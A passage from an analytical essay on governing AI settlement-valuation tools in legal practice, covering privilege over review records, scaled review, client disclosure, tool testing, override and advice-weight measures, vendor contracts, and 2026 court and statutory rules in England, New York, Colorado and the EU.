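In this example, the tool's estimate of $98,000 was so far below Alvarez's first estimate of $150,000 that he went back to the file and found the missing test.

The first and last entries are there because clients usually struggle to prove what would have happened with different advice. If Roberts later shows that her claim was worth $120,000, her stated minimum of $100,000 is evidence that she would have refused the offer. If it was worth $90,000, the same entry helps Alvarez. Better advice might have changed her minimum. Alvarez might also record it in a way that suits him, so she should confirm it herself by email.

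Filling in the page might take 20 minutes, which is reasonable for a signed release of an injury claim but far too long for one of Garfield's £2 reminder letters.

### Whether the record becomes evidence against its author

While Roberts's claim is open, attorney-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' preparatory work should normally keep the page from the insurer. This matters because the page contains her minimum settlement figure. Nobody should paste the page into a consumer chatbot, given the ruling in *Heppner*.

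Privilege does not protect Alvarez from Roberts, who would normally waive it by suing him. The record could then become her best evidence, for instance if he wrote 60% without interviewing the main witness. Some lawyers will respond by writing as little as possible, or by writing for a future jury. Adjusters using Colossus learned which entries produced the figure they wanted, and a box marked "reasons" would encourage lawyers to do the same.

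A careful lawyer still gains more from the record than he risks. It would support a defence of judgmental immunity by showing that he used his own judgment. In England, as *Keefe* suggests, a missing record could count against the firm. A careless lawyer is worse off with the record, but that gives clients little reason to oppose it.

Records that cover many cases have weaker protection from disclosure. A firm's spreadsheet of its software's errors is not advice to any client, so privilege may not apply, and the risk of disclosure could discourage firms from testing their tools. An insurer's claims file is partly an ordinary business record, and policyholders can often obtain it when they sue for bad faith.

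### Review scaled to the stakes

The ABA and the SRA expect closer review where the work is riskier. ACEDS lists ways to organise it, including checkpoints at key decisions, regular sampling, and triggers that send a matter to a person. The main reason for concentrating review on riskier work is that time is limited. A partner with 50 hours a year to review 200 settlements can spend 15 minutes on each, or a full hour on 50 of them. The partner can read a summary in 15 minutes, and with an hour may also be able to find anything it left out.

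A rule for sending claims to a partner for review works better if it doesn't depend on the software's output. If a firm sends a partner only the claims that the software values above $50,000, and the software values a $120,000 claim at $40,000, the partner who might have caught the error won't see the claim. The firm could instead select claims by the severity of the injury or the lawyer's first estimate, and add a few of the remaining claims at random.

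### Telling the client

The ABA and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce both expect lawyers to tell clients when AI shapes an assessment of their prospects. Clients have begun to set their own terms. Some accept controlled use of AI in secure systems while others prefer a ban, according to Caroline Hearn, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*.

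Disclosure matters because Roberts cannot ask how often the software is wrong if she doesn't know anyone used it. But a general clause in an engagement letter, signed months before any offer, would not prompt her to ask. The letters that Allstate agreed to send claimants had the same weakness. Wagner expects courts to examine whether a client's consent "meaningfully described that role or merely relied on generalized boilerplate". Disclosure is useful when it comes with the offer and covers the assumptions behind the number and how far the lawyer trusts that number.

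A lawyer may also use disclosure to pass the risk to the client. Roberts can decide how much risk to take at trial, but she is not qualified to approve a valuation model, and telling her about it should not excuse the lawyer from checking it.

### Testing the tool on closed cases

Some firms already require testing documents from vendors before using a tool, according to ACEDS. A firm can also run its own closed cases through the tool with the outcomes removed. This would partly solve the problem that the lawyer who has the case file doesn't have the tool's error rates, which the vendor holds.

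Cases that went to trial test the tool better than past settlements do, but most firms have few tried cases. If a firm finds 50 in which the tool gives a 60% chance of winning, and the tool is accurate, between 23 and 37 of them will usually be wins. If the tool overstated every chance by ten points, the average would be 25 wins, which is still within that range, so the tool would usually pass. The tool will also seem more accurate than it is if the vendor trained it on the same published verdicts. Malpractice insurers could pool results from many firms, and they have a financial reason to do so.

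A firm can run some checks without knowing the correct value. It can run the same file twice to see whether the figure stays the same, remove the nerve test to see whether the figure falls, and change the client's name to see whether the figure changes when it shouldn't. These checks can expose a tool that is unfit for use, though they cannot show that $133,000 is right. Hearn warns that an error in a firm's standard prompts can spread quickly across matters, so the firm should test its own prompts as well as the vendor's model.

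### Tracking how often people override it

Wagner's distinction between assistance and substitution suggests measuring how often a firm's lawyers override the software. If they follow it 99 times in 100, it may have replaced their judgment, whatever the firm's policy is, or it may be very good. The override rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and if a manager sets a target for it, lawyers will override recommendations just to meet the target.

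Researchers who study advice use a more informative measure, which needs the lawyer's first estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate).

Alvarez moved from $150,000 to $140,000 after the tool returned $133,000, so he gave it a weight of 10 ÷ 17, or about 0.6. One case is weak evidence, but if every associate in an office scores close to 1 for a year, the firm should find out why. The associates might have heavy caseloads, or the firm might require explanations only from people who disagree with the tool. A score near 0 is also a warning, since the firm may be paying for advice that its lawyers ignore to their clients' detriment.

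People can manipulate this measure too, by looking at the output before writing the first estimate. If the first estimate and the output are nearly identical, the result is meaningless because a tiny change can produce a huge weight.

### Contract terms that provide information

Damages capped at a year's fees will not cover a bad settlement, but a vendor contract can also give the firm information. ACEDS reports that some firms negotiate rights to audit the vendor, explanations of results, help tracing errors, and detailed logs. For a valuation tool, the most useful terms would probably be error rates by type of case, notice before the model changes, and a promise to keep old versions for as long as a client can sue. A firm could also ask that the liability cap not apply to defects the vendor knowingly concealed.

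A large firm may get these terms, but a two-lawyer practice will mostly accept what the vendor offers. Even under a generous contract, the vendor may not know its own error rate on settled claims. An unused audit right does no good, and it could hurt the firm if a client's lawyer asks why the firm never used it.

### Court rules on declaring AI use

The Civil Justice Council published its final report at the end of October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council made 15 recommendations and rejected any general duty on lawyers to declare their use of AI or name their tools. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that it also opposed making parties ask permission. Instead, the Council wants a practice direction, which would supplement the court rules, to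 restate who is responsible for accuracy and what penalties apply. The rule committee would still have to act on these recommendations.

The interim report gave two reasons against requiring lawyers to declare their use of AI. AI is becoming part of so many legal tools that lawyers may soon struggle to say where they used it, and declarations could lead to more questions and delay. Some American courts nevertheless require disclosure. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must carry a disclosure on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires lawyers to identify the tool and the passages it generated, and to certify that they have verified every citation.

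*Cassata* favours the Council's view, because on her own account the associate could honestly have declared that she used no AI.

The Council does want declarations for evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are already unsure what counts as influence, since even routine preparation might qualify. Expert witnesses would have to give enough detail about their use of AI for the other side to test it. In a settlement malpractice suit, an expert who used a valuation model to argue that the baker's true chance was 45% would have to explain how they used it.

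New York reached a similar position on lawyers' drafting. The court system's AI advisory committee argued in its annual report that signing a paper already certifies that nothing in it is fictitious, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). The resulting rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to independently verify what they file, according to LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026). The proposed version left judges free to ask about AI use later, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*.

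Existing rules are enough to punish lawyers, as the committee said, but they have been less effective at preventing errors. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, which Rovini describes, a New York appeals court found at least 23 invented cases across five filings. More than half were filed after the other side had pointed out the problem. The court sanctioned the lawyer $7,500 in total and the client $2,500 under rules that predate Part 161.

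None of this applies to ordinary settlement advice, which never goes before a judge. A child's settlement is one exception, because an English court must approve it, usually after reading a lawyer's opinion on its merits. Under the Council's approach, that lawyer would be responsible for the opinion but would not have to disclose that software had supplied the figure.

### Colorado's new act and the EU AI Act

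Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered some decisions about legal services, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. Writing in *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the January date.

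The new act does not cover legal services, so it would not govern software that a Colorado lawyer uses for settlement advice. It does cover insurance claims, but insurers subject to an existing state law on algorithms and consumer data count as complying with the new act in their insurance business. The act would therefore add little for a claimant like Roberts.

The act's remaining duties are a useful model for a firm's contracts and records. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about known limitations, the kinds of training data and important updates. Both must keep records for at least three years, though an English client usually has six years to sue. The act also voids some contracts in which one company agrees to pay for the other's wrongdoing. That rule covers only discrimination claims, so it would not void the indemnity that might leave the baker's firm paying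 for its vendor's mistake.

Enforcement may be light at first. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and Colorado's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The act also dropped its predecessor's compulsory impact assessments and risk programmes, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new act's liability terms may persuade companies to keep them.

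The EU AI Act's high-risk category for justice covers systems used by courts, or on their behalf, to research facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which the act's preamble describes as use by dispute resolution bodies whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's tool could therefore be high-risk, but a mediator's is less certain to qualify because a mediator does not normally impose a result. A lawyer's private valuation tool appears to fall outside the category even if it contains the same model. The act's insurance category does not help Roberts either, because it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

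### When sign-off becomes a ritual

The strongest objection to nearly every measure here is that a firm can name an owner, give that person a form and 500 files, and collect signatures that show who to blame. Datoo's comparison of the lawyer to a fuse describes this outcome, and in *Cassata* the firm pointed to its handbook once its associate was in trouble. A detailed record could make matters worse, because it would show that the associate didn't object but not why objecting was unrealistic.

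One proposal is to count a person's signature only if they had the means to refuse it. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good start. It requires reviewers to have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and avoid defaulting to the system's output. They must also know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its result. Zweifel-Keegan describes a similar test in California's new privacy regulations, which require a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The EU AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

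None of these tests expressly covers the time available for review. A claims handler who can spend half of a 40-hour week reviewing 60 recommendations has 20 minutes for each. No handler, however well trained, can read a thousand-page file in that time, so they will rely on the software's summary to check its recommended figure.

For this reason, Alvarez's record includes his caseload and how long the partner spent reviewing the file, which are evidence about the firm as well as about him. If he had 300 open cases and the partner's review took two minutes, Roberts's new lawyer could argue that the firm had made independent advice impossible. A firm that refuses to record these numbers is asking its associates to take responsibility for conditions they do not control.
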